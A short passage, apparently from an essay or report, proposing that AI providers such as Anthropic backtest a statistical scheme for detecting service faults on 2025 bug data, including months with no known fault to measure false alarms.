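Providers could run the missing trial on data they already hold. For the 2025 bugs, Anthropic could choose its series, baselines and thresholds using only records up to July, then replay the daily counts from August onward. The replay would also need to include months with no known fault, to measure how often the scheme raises false alarms.
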